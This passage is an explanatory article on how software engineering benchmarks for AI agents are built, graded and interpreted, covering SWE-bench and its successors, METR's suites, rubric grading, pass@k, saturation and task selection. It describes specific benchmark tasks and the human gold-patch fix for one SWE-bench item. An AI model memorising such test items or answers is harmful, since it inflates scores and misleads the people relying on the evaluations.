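# How AI software engineering benchmarks are built and what their scores show

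## What a coding benchmark is and how it produces a score

A software engineering benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers and AI companies use them to compare AI systems with one another, with their own earlier versions and sometimes with people. Each task has instructions, a starting environment (usually some existing code and a computer to run it on) and a grader that decides whether a solution succeeds. The main result is usually the percentage of tasks a system completes.

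Much of the vocabulary comes from the way programmers share work. A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. On GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's open-source software, people report a bug or ask for a feature by opening a written ticket called an issue. To address the issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code that a maintainer of the project reviews and may merge. A patch is the change itself, stored as a list of lines to add and remove. Many pull requests also include new unit tests, which are small programs that run one piece of the code and check the result. A unit test for an addition function might check that it returns 5 when given 2 and 3.

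A language model on its own only produces text, so to work on a repository it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), a program that gives the model tools, runs its commands, shows it the output and keeps track of what has happened so far. The model and harness together make an agent. A benchmark score measures the whole agent, even where a company lists only the model's name, because the choice of harness affects the result. The research organization METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) picks a harness for each new model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks before the real test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI upgraded its harness, its task environments and its limits on how much text a model could process, and models' scores rose significantly, according to the change log of its *SWE-bench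 Verified* page.

### One task from start to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned 2,294 GitHub issues from 12 popular Python projects into benchmark tasks. One task, django-11451, comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's function for checking a user's login details queried the database even when it had no username to look up, and the person who opened the issue wanted that to stop. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the request and the human-written fix.

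The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of Django as it stood just before a programmer fixed the problem. It doesn't see the fix or the tests. It has to find and edit the right function in a codebase of several thousand files. The human solution, known as the gold patch, adds two lines to one file so that the function returns immediately, without querying the database, if the username or password is missing. The agent's edit can differ from the gold patch as long as the code then passes the tests.

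Once the agent has finished, a grading program resets a clean copy of the repository to its state before the human fix, installs the software, adds the tests from the original pull request and applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not apply, the program tries to repair its formatting and gives a zero if that fails. Then it runs the tests and checks the results against two lists. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they indicate whether the agent has solved the problem. The pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, passed both before and after the fix, so they indicate whether the agent has broken something else. The task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure.

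Regression tests are meant to catch damage to existing features, which even a two-line change can cause. Just before the lines added in the human fix, the Django function looks for the username under a second name, because some websites identify users by something else, such as an email address. An agent that inserted the same two lines one step earlier would fix the reported problem but break logins on sites that rely on the second name.

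The Django fix is smaller than most. Jimenez and colleagues report that the median SWE-bench task has a 140-word issue, a codebase of just under 1,900 files, and a gold patch that changes about 15 lines. A submitted patch must pass every test used for scoring, which in the median task means one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests. Near misses score zero, including what Jimenez and colleagues call "Breaking Resolved", where a patch fixes the issue but damages other behavior.

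Comparing the agent's patch with the gold patch is a poor way to score it, because a huge number of different programs do the same thing. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made this point in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a standard measure of how far a text overlaps with a reference text. They also pointed out that programmers already judge code by running tests. Tests can reject correct work or let bad work through, but they at least measure what the code does.

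### Thresholds and rubrics

Some tasks have no natural finishing point. In one of the seven machine learning engineering tasks in METR's RE-Bench suite, the agent writes a graphics-chip program that computes running totals. The score depends on how fast the program handles 100 billion inputs, and a faster version may always be possible. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) converts such scores to a pass or a fail by setting the threshold at the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on the same task. For HCAST, METR's larger and more varied suite, the threshold is the target score that METR gave to its baseliners, the people it paid to attempt the tasks. A pass on RE-Bench thus means roughly "as good as a skilled person after a day's work", which is easier to interpret than a speed in seconds but depends on who those people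 were and what help they had. The RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools, which the paper notes may have raised their scores. The conversion also loses information, since an agent that falls just short of the human average gets the same zero as one that achieves nothing.

Other benchmarks use a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built by the coding company Cognition. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and the criteria, and marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed them. Automatic tests check some of the criteria, and a language model judges the rest, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. In one task, the agent has to write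 a new function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The warnings look the same on the screen, so a test of the output would not catch the difference. The solution still fails, because if someone later changed where the new function sends its text, the first line of those warnings would be separated from the rest. This is a judgment about good code, and Lu and colleagues accept that rubrics are subjective. As a check, they had each task's author write four solutions of different quality and confirm that the rubric gave them different scores.

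The same model can score very differently under tests and under a rubric, but much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench that also relies on tests, and 29.3% on FrontierCode, which uses a rubric. The FrontierCode figure appears to cover only the 50 hardest of its 150 tasks, since the 13.4% listed beside it for Opus 4.8 matches that model's result on those 50. On all 150 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%, compared with 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro.

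### Pass rate, saturation and construct validity

The pass rate is the share of attempts that satisfy the grader. Agents do not behave identically from one run to the next, so evaluators usually repeat each task and average the results: METR launches six runs per task, and Cognition five. A different approach is to count a task as solved if any one of several attempts passes. Chen and colleagues gave the standard formula for this. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass. The chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, include at least one success is

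pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 attempts of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The choice of k can transform a result: OpenAI's early coding model Codex solved 28.8% of one set of problems with a single attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Someone using a coding tool rarely has a hidden set of tests with which to pick out the one good attempt, so pass@1 is usually closer to what that person would experience.

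A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench, reached saturation in 2026. In February, OpenAI observed that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from defects in the tasks. By April the best score was 93.9%. Slow improvement is therefore weak evidence that scores can't rise much further. That month Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, called the benchmark saturated in a Hacker News discussion. Saturation can also affect only the top of a scale. METR measures a model's ability as a time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. It warns that its current tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours.

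Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. A SWE-bench score directly records how often an agent's patches passed certain tests in 12 Python projects. Reading it as a measure of "software engineering ability" is an inference that needs its own evidence. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of skills that such a score may not measure, including understanding requirements, designing a system, and reviewing other people's code.

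### From short functions to maintainers' rubrics

In 2021 Chen and colleagues at OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each require writing one short Python function. In a typical problem, the function must return the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The problems average about eight unit tests each. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing exercises. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems, a striking result at the time because GPT-3, the general-purpose model that preceded it, solved none.

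SWE-bench, introduced in October 2023, required models to find their way around existing code, which HumanEval had not. Jimenez and colleagues first tested models without agents, using a search program to select some files and having the model write a patch in one go. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The same group then built SWE-agent, a harness that let a model work on the repository step by step, and reached 12.47%, according to the SWE-bench website. In 2024 OpenAI worked with experienced software engineers to remove faulty tasks. Developers treated the resulting selection, SWE-bench Verified, as the standard test for about two years.

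METR's researchers timed skilled people on the tasks in RE-Bench (2024) and HCAST (2025) so that they could relate AI performance to human effort. The HCAST tasks that Kwa and colleagues used range from one minute to 30 hours of human work.

By autumn 2026 the benchmarks in use had changed again. Berndt and colleagues found nine coding benchmarks in the reports for three new models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. SWE-bench Verified was not among them. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appeared in all three reports, so readers cannot compare all three models on the other seven benchmarks from these reports alone. The table lists some of the newer suites alongside the older ones.

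| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | Write one short Python function | Unit tests |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | Resolve an issue in one of 12 Python projects | Fail-to-pass and regression tests |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | The same, on tasks that engineers had checked | Fail-to-pass and regression tests |
| RE-Bench | 7 | Improve a machine learning program or model | Threshold based on human scores |
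| HCAST | 97 in METR's 2025 study | Software, machine learning, security and reasoning tasks | Automatic scoring, with a target score where needed |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | Resolve issues in 41 repositories, 18 of them proprietary | Fail-to-pass and regression tests |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Make larger changes from short, newly written descriptions | Hand-written tests of behavior |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Complete complex tasks through a command line | Automatic tests |
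| FrontierCode | 150 | Produce a change that a maintainer would merge | Tests and a maintainer's rubric |

### Who relies on the scores

Companies routinely report benchmark scores when they present new models. Near the top of its September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI names three tests that the model "saturates". For coding, OpenAI reported 74.1% on DeepSWE and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (InfoQ, 2026). When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it published a table comparing the model's results with those of competing models. Researchers who design new harnesses use the same benchmarks to show that their methods help.

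The scores also inform safety decisions. Many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on what their models can do, as Kwa and colleagues note, so they need to measure those capabilities. OpenAI does this through its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding what protections a model needs. OpenAI says tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of the framework. The framework's thresholds can matter when a model is released. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra reached the level OpenAI labels Critical, although for cybersecurity and not for coding in general.

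A benchmark score that is too high makes a product look better than it is, while one that is too low can leave a company unaware of what its model can do. OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified with the second problem in mind, because faulty tests and vague task descriptions in the original SWE-bench could make models look less capable than they were.

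## Deciding what to measure and which tasks should represent it

Even a benchmark with perfect tests can mislead if people use its score to draw conclusions about work that its tasks don't resemble. A designer therefore starts by naming the ability that the score should describe, and then defines the target population, which is all the work that the ability covers, such as every change that professional programmers make to existing code. It makes sense to choose tasks and ask how well they represent that population only after these two steps. According to Berndt and colleagues, the research standards of ACM SIGSOFT, an association of software engineering researchers, similarly require the creators of a new benchmark to specify the quality they want to measure, the metrics, the measurement procedure and the task sample.

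Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, proposed a demanding criterion for language tests that also makes sense for coding. A clear improvement on a valid benchmark should come with a similar improvement on any other reasonable test of the same ability. They concede that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark meets this criterion. Designers can only match the tasks to the ability as closely as possible.

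### Population, pool and filters

Benchmark designers can't sample directly from everything programmers do, so they start with a pool of whatever material they can get and filter out unsuitable candidates. Either step can make the benchmark narrower.

SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from merged pull requests in 12 open-source Python projects, so it excludes private code and other languages. The first filter keeps only pull requests that resolve a GitHub issue and change the project's tests. Then 93 professional developers reviewed a random sample of 1,699 tasks and removed those with unclear issues or unsuitable tests, which left 500, according to *RealSWE* (2026).

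In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the codebase could finish about nine tasks in ten within an hour, and that only three tasks would take more than four hours. Brand and Denain attribute this largely to the filters. Pull requests that come with tests tend to be small, isolated fixes, and the check for clarity removes issues that an engineer with more background knowledge could have solved. Both filters have good reasons, since the grader needs tests and a vague issue forces the agent to guess, but they leave few tasks that are hard to specify.

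Filtering tasks sometimes removes a whole type of behavior from a benchmark. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, originally had 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse or ask for missing information. These were dropped because there were so few and because they would have required a person to be available to support the agent. As a result, the benchmark can't show whether an agent asks for missing information when it should.

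Convenience also affects which fields get benchmarks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government database of occupations. Computing and mathematics had by far the most tasks, although the field accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management had 1.4% of the tasks, even though the researchers classified 88% of management work as digital. They conclude that benchmark designers favor fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. SWE-bench covered 13.0% of the database's broad fields of work and 17.1% of its skills, which is reasonable for a programming benchmark but too narrow for a test of office work in general.

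Coverage is also uneven within software engineering. *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 273 benchmarks dating from 2014 onward. Code generation accounted for 31.8% of them, repair and maintenance for 10.7%, and finding security vulnerabilities for 5.4%.

### What the current suites measure

Berndt and colleagues examined how well the creators of current benchmarks carried out this first design step. They had found nine suites in the reports on three new models. One of the researchers, assisted by a language model, searched the publications that introduced the suites for a statement of the ability being measured. They excluded FrontierSWE from this part because its introductory blog post contained too little information. Of the other eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual had an explicit statement. For the remaining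 six, the researchers had to infer the ability from how the creators presented the tasks. For example, they labeled the ability for SWE-bench Pro "software development capability" because its creators wrote that the benchmark captures the complexity and diversity of real-world software development.

Readers can't judge whether a benchmark's tasks are the right ones unless they know what it is meant to measure. Even when a benchmark states its target, the target can be much broader than the tasks. DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual are both labeled "software engineering capability", but DeepSWE tasks require large code changes based on short descriptions, while SWE-bench Multilingual tasks require resolving GitHub issues.

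Seven of the eight suites report a pass rate, and two of them, FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas, also report results from their rubrics. In the eighth, Vibe Code Bench, the agent builds a web application and a second AI agent tests it in a browser by following a set of workflows, each made up of many small steps. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, so a partly working application can earn partial credit. The benchmark score is the average over all applications.

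The table is based on the descriptions by Berndt and colleagues, which do not give the source or languages of every suite.

| Suite | Tasks | Source and languages | Kinds of work | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | New tasks for 91 open-source repositories; 5 languages | Large changes from short descriptions | Hand-written tests of behavior |
| FrontierCode | 150 | New tasks by maintainers of 36 open-source repositories | Changes that a maintainer would merge | Automatic checks and a language model applying a rubric |
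| FrontierSWE | 34 | – | Implementation, scientific computing, optimization, visual reasoning, AI research | Automatic checks |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 | New tasks by experts for 18 open-source repositories | Answering questions about code (124), writing tests (90), refactoring (70) | Automatic checks and rubrics |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | GitHub issues from 42 repositories; 9 languages | Resolving issues | Tests |
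| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 | 17 JavaScript libraries | Fixing bugs in tasks with images or video | Tests |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | 41 repositories, 18 of them proprietary; several languages | Resolving issues | Tests |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Various, including work outside software projects | Complex tasks through a command line | Automatic tests |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 | Specifications that GPT-5 drafted and people revised | Building web applications | Workflows in a browser |

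Newer suites rely less on Python. SWE-bench Multilingual excludes it, according to the language list in *SWE-Replay* (2026). Of the 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks that *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined, 65 were in Python, 48 in Go, 26 in JavaScript and 11 in TypeScript.

Berndt and colleagues describe their study as preliminary. They did not audit how each suite's creators had checked its validity, and they stress that their findings suggest possible problems but do not show that any benchmark is invalid.

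### How the mix of tasks changes a score

Suppose that a model completes 80% of bug fixes and 40% of other tasks. (The numbers are invented.) If w is the proportion of bug fixes in a benchmark, the model's expected score, in percent, is

score = 80w + 40(1 − w)

The model scores 76% on a benchmark where 90% of the tasks are bug fixes, and 52% on work where 30% are. The 24-point difference comes entirely from the mix of tasks.

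The mix can also change which model looks better. A second invented model that completes 70% of bug fixes and 60% of other tasks would score 69% on the benchmark, 7 points below the first model, and 63% on the other work, 11 points above it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) showed this kind of instability in real results by ranking 55 language models on different combinations of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. The rankings varied widely, and with combinations of one size, any of six models could come first depending on the tasks chosen.

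If a benchmark reports results for each kind of task, readers can correct for its mix of tasks by reweighting the results to match their own work. This requires every task to be labeled, but the labels are incomplete. Berndt and colleagues checked seven suites, excluding FrontierSWE, and also FrontierCode because its dataset is not public. Six suites recorded each task's source repository, but only four recorded its programming language and two its difficulty. For difficulty, Terminal-Bench estimates how long an expert would need, while SWE-bench Pro only marks some tasks as hard. Task categories were more common but differed between suites. SWE-Atlas sorts tasks by activity, such as refactoring, and SWE-bench Pro sorts them by area of knowledge, such as databases.

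Reweighting is also unreliable when a benchmark has few tasks of a given kind. Refactoring makes up 4% of SWE-bench Verified, or about 20 tasks, so one more success raises the refactoring score by about five percentage points. If a benchmark has no tasks of some kind, reweighting can't help.

Two tasks with the same label can also be quite different. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, began their study because they wanted to test how well agents add features and couldn't tell which benchmark to use. They analyzed the gold patches of 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks, two made up mainly of bug fixes and three mainly of new features. For each patch they measured

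- spread, or how widely the change is distributed across the project's files and folders;
- novelty, the number of added lines divided by the number of added and deleted lines;
- centrality, which combines how much other code is connected to the changed code, how often programmers have recently edited those files, and how large and complex the changed functions are.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures. The two bug-fixing collections, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite, differed on all three. Some differences follow from how the designers built the tasks. FeatureBench removes at least 100 lines of working code from a project and requires the agent to restore the missing feature, so most of its gold patches only add lines and have a novelty close to 1. FeatBench excludes any change that adds or deletes a whole function, so its tasks involve modifying existing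 functions. A team that mostly extends old code would learn more from FeatBench, although both benchmarks are supposed to test new features.

These measures describe one reference solution, not the task's difficulty, but they are modestly associated with success. In tests of six agents, solved tasks tended to have lower spread and centrality than unsolved ones, though the researchers did not adjust for differences between the benchmarks.

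### Twelve repositories, nearly half of it Django

SWE-bench Verified is as concentrated by project as by kind of work. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) lists the number of tasks from each repository, and SWE-ABS reports the same counts.

| Repository | What the software does | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Django | Building websites | 231 |
| SymPy | Symbolic mathematics | 75 |
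| Sphinx | Producing documentation | 44 |
| Matplotlib | Drawing charts | 34 |
| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 32 |
| Astropy | Astronomy | 22 |
| xarray | Handling labeled data tables and grids | 22 |
| pytest | Running tests | 19 |
| Pylint | Checking code for errors and style | 10 |
| Requests | Sending web requests | 8 |
| seaborn | Statistical charts | 2 |
| Flask | Building websites | 1 |

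Django accounts for 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the top five repositories account for 83%. A ten-point improvement on Django therefore raises a model's overall score by 4.6 points, while the same improvement on Requests raises it by less than 0.2. Epoch AI noted that Django supplied 850 of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench, or 37%. OpenAI's selection of tasks for quality thus also made the benchmark less diverse. To account for this, the probe-and-refine paper reports results for Django and the other projects separately.

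The tasks are less varied than one would expect from 12 repositories, since only one comes from Flask and two from seaborn. All 12 are well-known public projects, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, according to Brand and Denain. Most professional programmers work on private code that models are unlikely to have seen in training.

### Choosing tasks that current models fail

Designers often want hard tasks, and an easy way to find them is to run current models on a pool of candidates and keep the ones the models fail, which researchers call adversarial filtering. APEX-Accounting began with 599 candidate tasks, grouped into "worlds", or shared settings. Leading models scored so high on these tasks that the results hardly separated them. The developers compared the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 16 hardest tasks in each world, and built the benchmark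 from the ten worlds with the lowest scores.

Hard tasks are statistically useful because they let a small benchmark distinguish between good models. Bowman and Dahl point out that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

Selecting tasks that particular models failed makes those models look worse in comparison with other models and with people. Suppose a model and a programmer each solve 90 out of 100 tasks and fail a different ten. If the designer keeps only the ten that the model failed, the model scores 0% and the programmer 100%, although they did equally well on the full set. A second model that also solves 90 tasks, but fails yet another ten, would score 100% too and wrongly appear to be a huge improvement over the first. In practice, models tend to fail many of the same tasks, so the distortion is usually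 smaller, but in the same direction.

Bowman and Dahl likewise criticize adversarial filtering for rewarding models that are different, whether or not they are better. It also removes tasks that test skills current models have already mastered, even if those skills are essential to the work, which leaves a less varied set. A later paper, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), warned that a test built against one model may be unduly hard for models of the same class but not for others. Using several models from different companies, as the developers of APEX-Accounting did, should reduce this problem. It does not make the comparison with people fairer, because people's mistakes played no part in the selection.

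METR made the opposite choice because it wanted to relate AI performance to human working time. Kwa and colleagues criticize benchmarks made up of tasks that current models struggle with, such as *HellaSwag* and *Humanity's Last Exam*. For HCAST, METR aimed for realistic tasks that require economically useful skills, not the hardest possible tasks for people or AI. It expected people with a few years of experience to be able to solve most of them. For an additional set of tasks that take only seconds, Kwa and colleagues wrote 71 questions before seeing any model's answers, then removed only the five that more than one person had failed.

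This makes the comparison with people fairer, but HCAST still isn't a random sample of software work, because METR needed tasks that a program could score and that an outsider could do without knowing the project's history. A suite with many moderately difficult tasks also runs out of hard ones sooner as models improve.

### Narrow benchmarks and narrow claims

A benchmark does not need to cover all of software engineering. A narrow benchmark is sound if people make an equally narrow claim from it, and its results are often easier to interpret than an average over unrelated kinds of work. In 2025, Brand and Denain wrote that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own. The best score reached 97% in September 2026, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026). Leaving aside leaked answers, that score is good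 evidence that models can fix such issues, but not that they can design a large system.

People can still misjudge how narrow the claim has to be. *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, from the software company JetBrains, tested open models that other developers had trained specifically to do well on SWE-bench. The researchers built three new sets of tasks from Django itself, in which models wrote a function from its description, completed a half-written function, or repaired a broken one. If the training had made the models better at working on Django in general, they should have improved on these tasks too. They had made large gains on SWE-bench, but their scores on the Django tasks and a separate set of programming puzzles fell more often than they rose. Even "better at working on Django" would therefore have been too broad a conclusion. However, these models were trained for one benchmark, so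 the result may not apply to leading models with much more varied training.

Shayanfar and colleagues recommend that a team choosing a coding agent first collect changes it has already made, measure them the same way as the benchmark's gold patches, and look for kinds of change that the benchmark lacks. Some of the team's changes will be hard to turn into tasks because they have no written request or no tests. The researchers advise listing them as known gaps, because leaving them out without saying so could make the evaluation easier than the team's actual work.

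## Taking tasks from the history of real repositories

A software project's history contains many finished changes that can serve as benchmark tasks. Each merged pull request records the code before and after a change, and many also come with a written request and tests. A small team can collect this material automatically, which researchers call mining, and produce thousands of tasks without writing any requests, solutions or tests. Most pull requests are unsuitable, however, so the quality of a mined benchmark depends on how its creators filter them.

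### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues started with the most downloaded Python packages in August 2023 and collected every pull request from 12 popular projects. They preferred popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have clearer contributor guidelines and more tests.

The first filter used GitHub's records to keep only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. A program identified linked issues by phrases such as "fixes #24" and test changes by words such as "test" in the file paths. The filter kept 11,407 of the 93,139 pull requests.

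The program then split each of these into the parts of a task. The issue's title and description became the instructions, the changes to test files became the hidden tests, and all other changes became the gold patch. The program put comments made before the programmer's first saved change in a separate hints field, which Jimenez and colleagues did not use in their experiments.

Next, the researchers had to make old code run. An old version of a project may need old versions of Python and many packages. Building a separate environment for every task would have been most reliable but taken the most work, while a single environment for each project would often have failed on older code. They compromised by building one environment by hand for each release of each project, guided by the project's documentation.

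For each candidate, a program then installed the old code and ran the test files, including the new tests, before and after applying the gold patch. Only one candidate in five survived. About half dropped out because something failed to install or run. Others ran but had no fail-to-pass test. Jimenez and colleagues also removed tasks whose tests called a function or class that the fix had introduced. The issue rarely mentions the names of these functions and classes, so a correct solution could fail just for using a different name.

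These filters help explain why so much of the benchmark comes from Django. Django and Matplotlib had almost the same number of pull requests, 16,914 and 16,545, but Django produced 850 tasks and Matplotlib only 184. Django's share rose from 18% of the pull requests to 25% of the candidates and 37% of the final tasks. Nobody chose this mix, which probably reflects how consistently each project's developers linked their fixes to issues, wrote tests and kept old versions easy to install.

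### Expert review for SWE-bench Verified

A gold patch can pass a task's tests even if a programmer could not work out from the issue what those tests require. To catch such mismatches, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of the 1,699 tasks from which it selected SWE-bench Verified in 2024. The experts also looked for tests that could fail for unrelated reasons, such as the operating system or the version of Python. OpenAI removed bad tasks without repairing them and kept 500. Its own audit in 2026 found some problems that the review had missed.

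### Larger changes and private code in SWE-bench Pro

Careful review did not remove the small tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of its 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, excluded such small edits from their own benchmark. Its average gold patch changes 107 lines in about four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files for the original SWE-bench.

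They also divided the benchmark into three parts with different levels of access.

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can see the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, to check later whether developers have tuned models to the public part |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects bought from startups | Private, but with published results |

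All the open-source projects have copyleft licenses, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. They also limited each repository to 100 tasks, so that no project could dominate the benchmark as Django does in SWE-bench.

Another major change is that people wrote the instructions for each task, so Deng and colleagues did not need a well-written issue. They looked for pairs of consecutive versions of the code where the second resolved a problem, then had people describe the task. The description includes a problem statement, a list of requirements based on the gold patch and the tests, and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests call.

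One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every published book. The agent has to add Google Books as a backup source of book information. The problem statement explains why this would help, and the requirements supply details that an outsider could not guess. For example, the new function must be named `stage_from_google_books`, and if a search returns more than one book, the program must log a warning and skip the result.

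GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the added requirements and names, but only 8.4% without them. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions for not matching details the agent wasn't given. But the requirements also contain information that makes the work easier, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, a high score mainly shows that an agent can implement a detailed specification. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not measure how well agents resolve ambiguity.

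SWE-bench Pro was expensive to produce because professional engineers built the environments by hand, and reviewers checked whether each fail-to-pass test was relevant to the task and not too broad. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public part, or 25.9% when the researchers limited spending to $2 per task, and 15.7% on the commercial part. The commercial part's private code adds realism, but its score is hard to interpret because outsiders can't inspect those tasks for mistakes. Despite the manual checks, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

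### Other languages and visual problems

SWE-bench Multilingual applies the original SWE-bench method to nine languages other than Python. Kabir, who developed it with the SWE-bench team, started with the most popular GitHub repositories in these languages. About 30% of the selected repositories were excluded because they would not build on a local computer or took too long to build or test.

Kabir then read the candidate issues and rejected any that lacked detail, that the programmer had solved differently from the way the issue proposed, that shared a pull request with other issues, or whose tests would reject valid solutions. Kabir also left out bug reports that relied on a link to an online demonstration, because many agents at the time could not open links. The 300 remaining tasks are few enough to run quickly, but they had less scrutiny than those in SWE-bench Verified. A single author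 collected them, according to *SWE-smith* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of these tasks, compared with 63% of SWE-bench Verified. Kabir suggests that models are better at Python than at other languages. That is plausible, but nobody had rated the difficulty of the new tasks, so they may have been harder.

For *SWE-bench Multimodal*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) looked for problems that involve images, which appear in only 5.6% of the original SWE-bench tasks. They chose 17 JavaScript libraries with uses such as drawing maps, charts and diagrams. Of about 135,000 pull requests, 1,478 resolved an issue and had an image or video in the issue or the tests. The researchers spent an average of ten hours per repository getting the software to run, but could run only 679 of the candidates. They repeated the tests ten times and removed inconsistent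 ones, which left 643 tasks, then excluded 24 that were impossible to solve.

Reviewers judged that 83.5% of the tasks with images in the issue would not be feasible without the images. The change of programming language also showed that some harnesses were closely tailored to SWE-bench. Agentless, which had performed well on SWE-bench, solved none of the new benchmark's practice tasks until the researchers replaced its Python-specific components.

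### Automatic collection in SWE-rebench

Manual setup restricts a benchmark to a few dozen projects. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), from the cloud computing company Nebius, automates the setup with a language model. The model reads files that may contain installation instructions and writes a recipe for installing the project and running its tests. If the recipe fails, the model tries to correct it using the error messages.

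This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. That rate is low, but there were enough repositories to yield 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 projects. The researchers selected 294 of these tasks as a benchmark. They continue to collect new tasks so that they can test models on issues more recent than the models.

Badertdinov and colleagues could not have people review thousands of tasks, so they trained a language model on the expert reviews from SWE-bench Verified. On reviews it had not seen, the model's accuracy was 81% for whether a task would take more than an hour, 79% for whether the issue was clear, and 67% for whether the tests were fair. About 80% of the issues in that sample had the same clarity label, so always choosing that label would have been just as accurate. They attach the model's judgments to the tasks as labels that users can filter by,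 and warn that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone. A low score on automatically collected tasks may therefore reflect faults in the tasks as well as weaknesses in the model being tested.

The second version, described in *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 programming languages. An agent now sets up each repository by trying commands and responding to the results. The tests run three times, and a task is kept only if the results stay the same. Three language models then assess the issue, and all three must rate it clear enough. The table compares the number of tasks kept in four of these projects.

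| Benchmark | Candidates after the first filters | Final tasks | Share kept | Who or what set up the environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 11,407 | 2,294 | 20% | Researchers |
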